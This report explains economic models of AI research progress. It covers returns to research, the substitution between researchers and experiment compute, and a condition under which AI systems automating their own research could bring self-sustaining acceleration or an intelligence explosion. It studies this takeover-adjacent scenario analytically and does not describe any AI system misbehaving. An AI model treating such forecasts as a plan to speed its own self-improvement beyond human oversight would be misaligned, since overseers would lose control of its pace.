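The weights in such an index depend on the share of spending that goes to people. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated this share for GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, all announced between 2020 and 2023. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing each model, computing hardware for 47–64%, and energy for the rest. Excluding equity pay, staff accounted for 19–33%.

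Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs by multiplying the number of contributors named on each model's paper by the fraction of their time spent on the project, their pay and the project's length. Each of these numbers is uncertain. For three of the models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the project, with a range of 5–80%. If the true figure were 40%, staff costs estimated at one-third of the total cost would rise to one-half. They put typical annual pay, including equity and overheads, at $330,000, with a range of $210,000 to $690,000.

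They also assumed that total development compute, including experiments and failed attempts, was 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run. More recent evidence that final runs use only a minority of research compute suggests the multiple is now near the top of that range or above it, which would make the staff share smaller. One-third is therefore a reasonable estimate of the staff share for these four models, but a weak guide to its size in 2026.

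### The research equation

Whichever measure of effort a modeller chooses, the next step is to relate it to the growth of A. Most models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

The left side is how much A rises per year. On the right, L is the number of researchers, or another measure of research labour. The full equation also has a constant multiplier, which equals 1 if L is measured in suitable units.

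The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. With λ = 0.5, ten people working for one month achieve about a third as much as one person working for ten months.

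The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = L^λ × A^(−β).

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time A doubles, so the same researchers add the same absolute amount each year. If β is 2, the growth rate falls to a quarter with each doubling. If β is negative, past discoveries make further growth easier.

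On a steady path, A and L both grow at constant percentage rates. The left side of the second equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. Taking logarithms gives

λ × ln L − β × ln A = constant.

Differentiating with respect to time, with g for each growth rate, gives λ × g_L = β × g_A, and therefore

r = λ / β = g_A / g_L.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles each time research effort doubles. If the number of researchers doubles every year and A triples, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If both triple, r is 1.

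Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r using cumulative effort, meaning all the research ever done in the field. On a steady path the two definitions agree, because the total of an exponentially growing quantity grows at the same rate as the quantity. With r = 0.7, for example, each doubling of A takes 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, doublings of cumulative effort, so cumulative effort must grow to 2.7 times its earlier total.

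### What happens if effort stops growing

Suppose λ and β are both 1, A is now 1, and both A and research effort have been tripling every year. A's growth rate is then ln 3, or 1.10 a year. If effort stays at today's level, the equation makes dA/dt constant, so A rises by 1.10 every year. After three years A is 1 + 3 × 1.10, or 4.3, instead of the 27 it would have reached if effort had kept tripling.

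For other values of β, with effort fixed and g as the starting growth rate,

A = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β).

The table compares two cases in which r is 1.

| Years from now | Effort keeps tripling | Effort fixed, λ = β = 1 | Effort fixed, λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

Before effort stopped growing, the two cases were identical, with A and L both tripling every year, so nobody could have distinguished them using data from that period. A modeller therefore needs to know β, not just r, to forecast what happens when hiring slows, and needs λ to predict the effect of suddenly doubling the number of researchers.

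### Evidence from the wider economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that they are. It compares research effort with progress in the US economy as a whole and in several industries. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results in fields from agriculture to semiconductors imply that steady progress takes ever more research. Semiconductors are the most relevant case for AI, because exponential improvement like Moore's law can look automatic when it depends on a growing research effort.

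For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured A by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. They measured effort by dividing US investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. Assuming λ = 1, they estimated β at about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. On a steady path, doubling research effort would raise productivity by only 25%.

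They could only study cases where they could find a suitable measure of effort. They wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, for instance, but couldn't build a series that covered research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Guzey and colleagues have argued that using other reasonable measures of effort changes the results, especially for Moore's law.

When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the US data, they also found that it gives only imprecise separate estimates of λ and β. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort 5.15%, so the simple ratio of growth rates gives r = 0.27. Their fuller statistical model gave a similar 0.25. But research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974. When λ and β are estimated separately, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − ρ², which here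 reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three. The best estimates were λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5.

The data could not rule out λ = 0 (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r therefore depends on a belief that has to rest on other evidence, that more researchers raised productivity. The measure of productivity can also be wrong. For China from 1978 to 2004, one source puts productivity growth at 3.6% a year and another at around zero, mainly because they use different figures for economic output.

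### Evidence from software

Software is a closer comparison with AI. Erdil and colleagues had the best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently since 2013. In the research equation, exponential growth in effort eventually leads to exponential growth in A, so they converted Stockfish's Elo gains into efficiency, counting about 100 points as a doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the project's testing platform. The two series were much less correlated than in the US data, which allowed them to estimate λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1.

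That makes r about 0.83. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests 23%, so the simple ratio of these growth rates would have been 2.4, nearly three times as high. The ratio is reliable only near a steady path. In the worked example with fixed effort, A more than doubles in the first year, so dividing by zero effort growth would make the ratio infinite even though the true r is 1.

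The Stockfish estimate also has weaknesses. Fishtest counts experiments rather than people, so λ here is closer to the return on extra testing than to the effect of crowding among researchers. Effort may also respond to progress, if volunteers run more tests when the program seems to be improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but didn't find one. Their model with a free λ predicted the last fifth of the data only slightly better than a model in which effort had no influence.

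For four other fields, they had a single long-run growth rate for A and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. They started from a wide range of possible values for r, 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it. The table gives 90% intervals for these fields and standard errors for the other two.

| Field | Measure of effort | Estimated r | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, assuming λ is positive | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 (standard error 0.06) | 0.27 |
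| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Authors | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and its growth rate for A is among the least certain. Erdil and colleagues inferred that rate from Moore's law and Fichte, Hecher and Szeider's comparison of old and new solvers. The reinforcement learning figure measures savings in training data rather than compute. Computer vision is closest to modern AI, and its interval runs from below 1 to above it.

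### Estimating r for frontier AI

For language models, there is too little data to calculate much more than the simple ratio. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and research effort both triple each year, which gives r = 1. The result is sensitive to both numbers. If A grows 2.7× a year, as estimated for pretraining, and the number of researchers triples, r is 0.9. If A grows 10× a year, which is Ho's guess for the whole training process, and the number of researchers only doubles, r is 3.3. Neither calculation accounts for the kind of error that arose when the simple ratio was used for Stockfish.

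Eth and Davidson guess that r is between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which leaves out post-training and new capabilities, and argue that including each of these could raise it by up to a factor of two. They also divide a 28% annual improvement in algorithms in general by 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives r = 4, though they say to treat this figure with particular caution.

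Estimates of r are too high when A includes gains from effort that the input measure leaves out. This can happen when the measure omits spending on data, or when it omits experiments and experiment compute is growing faster than the number of researchers. Suppose A triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles and experiment compute quadruples. With researchers as the only input, r is 1.6. If research effort gives equal weight to people and experiments, it grows by the square root of 2 × 4, or 2.8×, and r falls to about 1.06.

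## Modelling research that needs both people and experiments

Researchers need computing power to test ideas for better algorithms. Before adding this experiment compute, E, to the research equation, a modeller needs to know how much of it companies use and how far extra people can make up for a shortage.

### How much computing goes on experiments

Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research and development computing on the final training runs of the models it released. It based the estimate on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. According to those reports, the year's costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research. The research figure is an accounting charge that spreads the bill over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research bill $2 billion.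 It then combined research and training into a total of $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives about $390 million, most of the roughly $500 million total for final runs. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research.

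Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those bills with the estimated cost of the companies' released models.

| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
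|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a company behind the frontier can copy what works and experiment less, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations probably differ. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers debug code or wait for the next run. If final runs reach 35% utilisation and everything else reaches 15%, then final runs that take 10% of the spending account for 21% of the operations, and E is about four times T. The OpenAI split may also be out of date. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, about seven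 times its 2024 total.

### What past innovations needed

A company's spending shows how much computing it chose to use, which may be far more than a discovery requires. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at individual discoveries instead. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the computing for every experiment in the paper that introduced it.

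Some needed very little computation. All the experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which a single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, usually because they made an existing calculation more efficient, which could be shown without a full training run. These could still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

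Among the other innovations, the number of operations used grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86–3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14× (1.44–2.76). Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year, so the compute used in published experiments has roughly halved each year relative to a frontier run. Barnett calculated that if a regulator had capped each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

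The method misses a lot of computing, including failed attempts, earlier work that the innovation built on, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and anything that companies kept secret. Barnett therefore calls his figures lower bounds on the computing researchers used. The discoveries could have required less than these figures, because researchers with less computing might have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. His count also gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor improvement, so losing half the innovations could mean losing much more or much less than half the progress. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation that needs training runs will use about 10²⁴ operations, and a cap at that level would start to constrain research.

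### A formula for research effort

The usual way to combine two inputs is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

R = (γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Research effort, R, then replaces the number of researchers, L, in the research equation. E and L are easiest to measure relative to today, so that both start at 1. The weight γ (gamma) is then today's elasticity of effort with respect to experiment compute. The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, E^γ × L^(1−γ).

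Suppose a company hires ten times as many researchers, keeps E fixed, and the two inputs have equal weights. With σ = 2, the inner exponent is ½. The square root of 10 is 3.16, its average with 1 is 2.08, and squaring that gives 4.3, so effort rises 4.3×. With σ = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1. The average of 1/10 and 1 is 0.55, and the inverse of that is 1.8, so effort rises only 1.8×.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | Unlimited researchers |
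|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46× | 4.3× | no limit |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

When σ is below 1, adding research labour can speed up progress only up to a limit, though that limit may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through a case that corresponds to σ = 0.83, in which unlimited research labour speeds up software progress about 30-fold.

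Spending data can be used to set γ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies this to OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, adding their equity pay and using a broader measure of research compute together raise that share to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill settled on 67%. With that weight and σ = 1, having ten times as many researchers increases effort by a factor of only 2.1, compared with 3.2 if the weights are equal.

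Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's computing budget grows by 1.3 a year in natural logs (3.7×) and its staff by 0.85 (2.3×). With the same weights, the average is 1.15, so effort grows about 3.2× a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year (1.1 in natural logs), returns to research, r, are 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. But the computing figure measures growth in spending, and each dollar has bought more computing every year. Adding the recent 1.49× annual gain in price-performance lowers r to about 0.77.

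### Estimating σ from company budgets

When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company buys more of it per researcher. How much more depends on σ:

ln(E / L) = σ × ln(w / q) + constant,

where w is the wage and q is the price of a unit of computing. If w / q rises tenfold and companies respond by using 100 times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2. If they use only 3.2 times as much, σ is 0.5.

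Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to data on DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They report 27 observations, one per company per year, although those ranges cover only 25 company-years. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences in productivity between companies don't affect the result.

Whitfill and Wu combined their headcount and wage data with rental prices for the chips each company was probably using, such as A100s from Microsoft for OpenAI in 2022 and H100s in 2024. No company publishes a series for its research compute, E, so they estimated it by adding up the training compute of the models each company released in a year and dividing by three. They chose three because The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

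The fit gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies were spending a growing share of their money on it. If people and computing were hard to substitute for each other, companies should have spent a larger share on people as computing got cheaper.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest model. The number a company can afford is x × E / T, where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. The price of one such experiment is q × T / x, which can rise even as computing gets cheaper. If q falls tenfold while T grows 1,000-fold, for example, the price rises 100-fold. Putting the number of experiments in place of E changes the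 equation to

ln(E / L) = σ × ln(w / q) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant.

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 with the guesswork included). A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, hiring more researchers without running more near-frontier experiments would add nothing. The reasoning is the reverse of the earlier case, because near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages and companies still spent a growing share of their money on them.

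| Data used | σ for all computing | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That slightly overstates the similarity, because the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, though only by about one standard error.

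Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the equation without T were correct, adding T should not have changed σ. This favours the near-frontier version, but their estimate of E weakens the argument. They set E to T / 3, so the left side of the equation is ln T − ln L − ln 3. Once ln T is also on the right side, the coefficient on w / q shows only whether headcount moved with prices at a given T. The assumption also fixes E / T at one-third in every year, so the data contain no variation in the number of near-frontier experiments. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate "badly wrong". One-third also looks far too low, given how little of OpenAI's $3 billion for training went on final runs, but that matters less because a constant error in the ratio changes only the constant in the equation.

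The estimate of 2.58 has a different problem. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient, so the useful quantity of experiment compute is A × E, and its price has fallen faster than q. Including A adds (σ − 1) × ln A to the right side of the original equation. If w / q rises 1.4× a year and A rises 2.7×, a measured slope of 2.58 corresponds to a true σ of about 1.4. A cancels out in the near-frontier version because it raises the efficiency of the experiments and the final run equally.

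In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. They said it was still unclear whether larger training runs create a need for more experiment compute.

### Are small experiments enough?

A company whose E is four times T can run four full-sized experiments, 40 at a tenth of the size, or 4,000 at a thousandth. If T then grows fivefold and E stays the same, all three numbers fall by 80%. Whether that slows research depends on how small an experiment can be and still be useful.

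Small tests may be enough partly because researchers can choose which experiments to run. With more time per experiment, they can design each one better, drop weak ideas before testing them, and use small runs to decide which large ones are worth doing. Barnett's list of innovations supports this, since a quarter of them needed almost no computing operations and the published experiments grew more slowly than frontier models. But many of those papers may come from researchers who could not afford larger experiments, and companies may have repeated the tests at scale before adopting the methods.

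Josephson argues the opposite, that the improvements with the largest effect at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The sparse attention that Sanderson and colleagues tested shows how this can happen. Its disadvantage almost disappeared in the larger of their two models, but a team limited to the smaller one would have rejected it. The Transformer's gain over older designs also grew with compute, but it was already large in the original experiments on eight chips. A scale-dependent improvement therefore needs large experiments only if its advantage doesn't show at small scale, and nobody has counted how many improvements are like that.

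Past budgets are some evidence against a low σ in the version without T. Training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Suppose E grew as much, the number of researchers grew 100-fold, and σ was 0.5 with equal weights at the start. By the end, people would have been so scarce relative to computing that a 1% rise in E would have raised effort by only 0.0001%. A company in that position would have had almost no reason to buy more research computing, yet OpenAI was spending more on it than on salaries. Either σ is higher than 0.5 or the computing needed per experiment has grown along with the models.

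Even if experiments must keep up with the frontier, researchers may get around the limit by raising x. A team that learns to predict full-scale results from runs half as large can test twice as many ideas with the same E. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but if more or better researchers can raise it, labour can replace computing in a way that their near-frontier estimate rules out.

### Experiments on research itself

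Ho and Whitfill think statistical work on the existing data has yielded most of what it can, and propose experiments instead. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. Random assignment would remove a bias in company data, where the groups with the most compute may also have the best people. Another experiment would develop algorithms in small training runs and test how often they still work in large ones, which would show how small a useful experiment can be. They also suggest measuring how much of software progress comes from better data.

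The scaling test is the hardest, because checking whether a method works at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run. Very few organisations have that much, and Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments alone to settle the question.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomise both labour and compute across teams. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of people or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would need very precise answers. In the table for equal weights, doubling the researchers multiplies effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. A tenfold increase multiplies effort by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively, so an experiment with a large change in one input would be much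 more informative.

### Does hardware cause algorithmic progress at all?

All of these models assume that computing helps researchers find algorithms. Part of the original evidence was that algorithms and hardware had made similar contributions in fields such as chess programs and SAT solvers. Matthew Barnett (who did not write the study of 36 innovations) pointed this out in Epoch AI's 2023 report *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. He considered three possible sources of better algorithms: theoretical insight, ideas that become useful only once hardware is fast enough, and experiments that take a lot of compute. Theoretical insight has no obvious reason to keep pace with hardware, but the other two do, a point he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. On that basis he tentatively concluded that compute was the main driver of both kinds of progress.

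The two hardware explanations belong in different parts of a model. Ideas that need fast hardware appear as gains that grow with T, while experiments enter through E. A modeller who includes both has to divide the historical growth of A between them to avoid counting some of it twice.

The coincidence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a third factor could drive both hardware and algorithms. In AI, the obvious candidate is investment, which pays for both chips and researchers, so T and A would rise together even if researchers learned nothing from experiments. Broader candidates, such as the speed at which researchers learn, communicate and adopt new tools, should also affect other technologies, but few of those have improved as fast as computers. Investment in AI doesn't have that problem, but it can't explain why the pattern appeared in chess programs and SAT solvers long before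 the current boom.

The explanations imply different outcomes if the supply of chips shrinks while funding and staff stay the same. If experiments drive progress, A should grow more slowly, but if money or talent is the common cause, A should keep growing at about the same rate. US export controls on AI chips come close to testing this. Peter Barnett expects them to have little effect on algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the kinds of experiments he catalogued. Either result would be hard to interpret, since companies short of chips also have more reason to look for algorithms that save compute.

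Hardware price-performance began to improve much faster in mid-2024. If cheaper experiments lead to better algorithms, the growth of A should have sped up some time afterwards, but estimates of A are too imprecise to show whether it did. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether advances come mostly from organisations with a lot of compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work, though those researchers often work at those organisations.

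AI researchers give compute a large but not overwhelming role in AI progress. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the decline in the cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the decline in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. The differences were fairly small, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the view that cheap computing is the dominant driver.

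An answer of 30% less progress implies an elasticity of log 0.7 / log 0.5, or 0.51. But many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and an answer of 100% implies an infinite elasticity. Grace and colleagues suspected that some people had misunderstood the question, which was ambiguous. If the cost of computing fell 100-fold, half the decline could mean a 50-fold fall or, on a log scale, a 10-fold one. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for researchers and computers, and both help to produce algorithms. The five answers therefore can't serve as separate elasticities in a model, even if every respondent understood the question.

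## Adding AI systems to the research workforce

In the research equation so far, research effort, R, is something companies buy by hiring people and running experiments. AI systems now do part of the work, so capability, C, also raises R. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Other technologies have similar loops, since better chips run better chip-design tools, but AI systems may come to do a much larger share of the work on their successors.

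Even a fully automated laboratory can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues use this point to dispute the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines. They look for the conditions under which AI progress would accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that goes to infinity in finite time.

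### Deriving the condition

Eth and Davidson illustrate the problem with a toy model in which AI does all the research. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The first doubling therefore takes two months. If the second doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months to write them. If the third needs 18, the four researchers take four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

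Now suppose the second doubling needs only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months in total, though physical limits would prevent this. Progress accelerates if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, which means returns to research, r, are above 1, and slows if it more than doubles.

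AI does only part of the research today, so a more general condition is needed. When R replaces the number of researchers in the research equation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is R^λ × A^(−β). Suppose A rises by 1% while staff, experiment compute and training compute stay the same.

1. Capability rises by m%, where m is the elasticity of capability with respect to A.
2. Research effort rises by x × m%, where x is the elasticity of effort with respect to capability.
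3. The extra effort raises the growth rate of A by λ × x × m%.
4. The next ideas are harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%.

The growth rate rises overall if λ × x × m is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β, and using r = λ / β, gives

r × x × m > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by drawing the variables as a network, multiplying the elasticities along each loop and adding the products. The condition doesn't depend on full automation. Progress could accelerate while people still do much of the research, if each gain in capability adds enough effort, and it could slow down after people have stopped doing research. Eth and Davidson's test is the special case in which AI does all the research and effort is proportional to A, so that x × m is 1.

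### What an ECI point has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into the condition by defining C as the exponential of a model's ECI score. Then m is the number of ECI points gained when the natural log of A rises by 1, and x is the rise in the log of research effort per ECI point. The choice of scale doesn't affect the result, because if Epoch AI halved the size of an ECI point, m would double and x would halve.

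They estimate m at 6.5 by fitting a line to the ECI scores and training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database. On that slope, doubling compute adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds 15. They then assume that better algorithms raise capability exactly as much as more compute does, which is the simple product A × T again. For returns to research they use r = 1. The condition becomes

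1 × x × 6.5 > 1,

so x has to exceed 0.154. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as 15% more research effort per ECI point. Since x measures a change in logarithms, the exact figure is e^0.154, or about 17% more. There is a simple reason for the number. One more ECI point takes 17% more effective compute, and with r = 1, algorithms that are 17% better take 17% more research effort. Each point has to supply enough effort to pay for the next one.

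Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Meeting the condition would have required Anthropic's research productivity to rise by about 15% when its staff switched to the new model.

To compare this with what has happened, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies had not then conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a 9% gain. In logs, x is 0.087, so the left side of the condition is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

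The table shows what happens when A doubles, which adds 4.5 ECI points, if outside inputs stay fixed and λ and β are both 1.

| Extra effort per ECI point | Research effort after A doubles | Growth rate of A, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1× | 0.50× |
| 9% | 1.48× | 0.74× |
| 17% | 2× | 1× |
| 22% | 2.46× | 1.23× |

At 9% per point, AI labour offsets about half of the slowdown (on a log scale) but doesn't reverse it. The feedback loop can still greatly amplify the growth that rising outside inputs produce. If its strength stayed at 0.56, it would eventually multiply that growth by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

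In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". A change in any of the three numbers could change the verdict. With x at 0.087, the condition holds if r is above 1.8, which is well inside Eth and Davidson's range of about 1 to 4. The slope of 6.5 may be too high, because it can include gains that came from better algorithms rather than from compute. A slope of 4 would raise the threshold to 28% per point. Scale-dependent improvements are a further problem, because with them capability may respond differently to A and to T.

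The least certain number is x, as Whitfill and Cunningham say in their note. The fourfold gain is a poor measure of it, because research also needs experiments, so a gain in engineers' productivity raises research effort by less. If labour has a weight of one-third and experiments two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6×, and the strength of the loop falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

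An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose, for illustration, that AI had raised research effort only 1.3× after the first 12 points and 4× after all 16. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added 32%, nearly twice the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think x has been increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

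### Measured and claimed productivity gains

In the only controlled trial they cite, a 2025 METR study, AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. It tested early-2025 tools, so it is useful mainly as a starting point. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4× to 2×. The fourfold figure, also self-reported, comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has also said that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

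If each figure were a true gain in research effort over the same 16 ECI points, the condition would give these results:

| Gain | Source | Per ECI point | Strength of the loop (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | METR survey, low end | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2× | METR survey, high end | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4× | Anthropic staff | 9% | 0.56 |
| 8× | Anthropic, lines of code | 14% | 0.84 |
| 12× | Needed to reach the threshold | 17% | 1 |

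All of the reported gains fall short, and most of their known biases would inflate them. People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in high figures. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Lines of code are an even looser measure of output, because AI tools can write longer programs that achieve no more, and the eightfold rise is measured from a year before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed. The surveys also compare working with AI to working without it, whereas the condition depends on x, the extra effort from a slightly better model. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial in which some researchers use a more capable model than others.

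In tests, AI systems working alone show strengths and weaknesses that are hard to combine into one number. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. In four attempts at fully autonomous research, Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in the AI systems' judgement and execution.

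### Estimating x from spending

Budget shares, which equal elasticities for a cost-minimising company, offer a way to estimate x without asking anyone about productivity. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI labour as

K × C^γ,

where K is research inference compute and γ (a different γ from the weight on experiment compute) converts quality into quantity. If γ is 0.2, a 1% rise in C is worth as much as running 0.2% more copies. Then

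x = γ × S,

where S is the share of research spending that goes on K. An Epoch AI study by Villalobos and Atkinson, which compared the benefits of extra compute in training with extra compute when a model runs, implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 on the ECI scale.

Nobody outside the companies knows S, the share of research spending that goes to AI labour. At the top of the range for γ, x reaches the threshold if S is 51%, and at the bottom, x falls just short even if S is 100%. If S were 10%, x would be at most 0.03 and the strength of the loop 0.2. The fourfold gain at Anthropic would require S to be at least 29%, so either the company already spends heavily on AI labour, or the gain is exaggerated, or the estimate of γ is out of date. The last is quite possible, since the estimate combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

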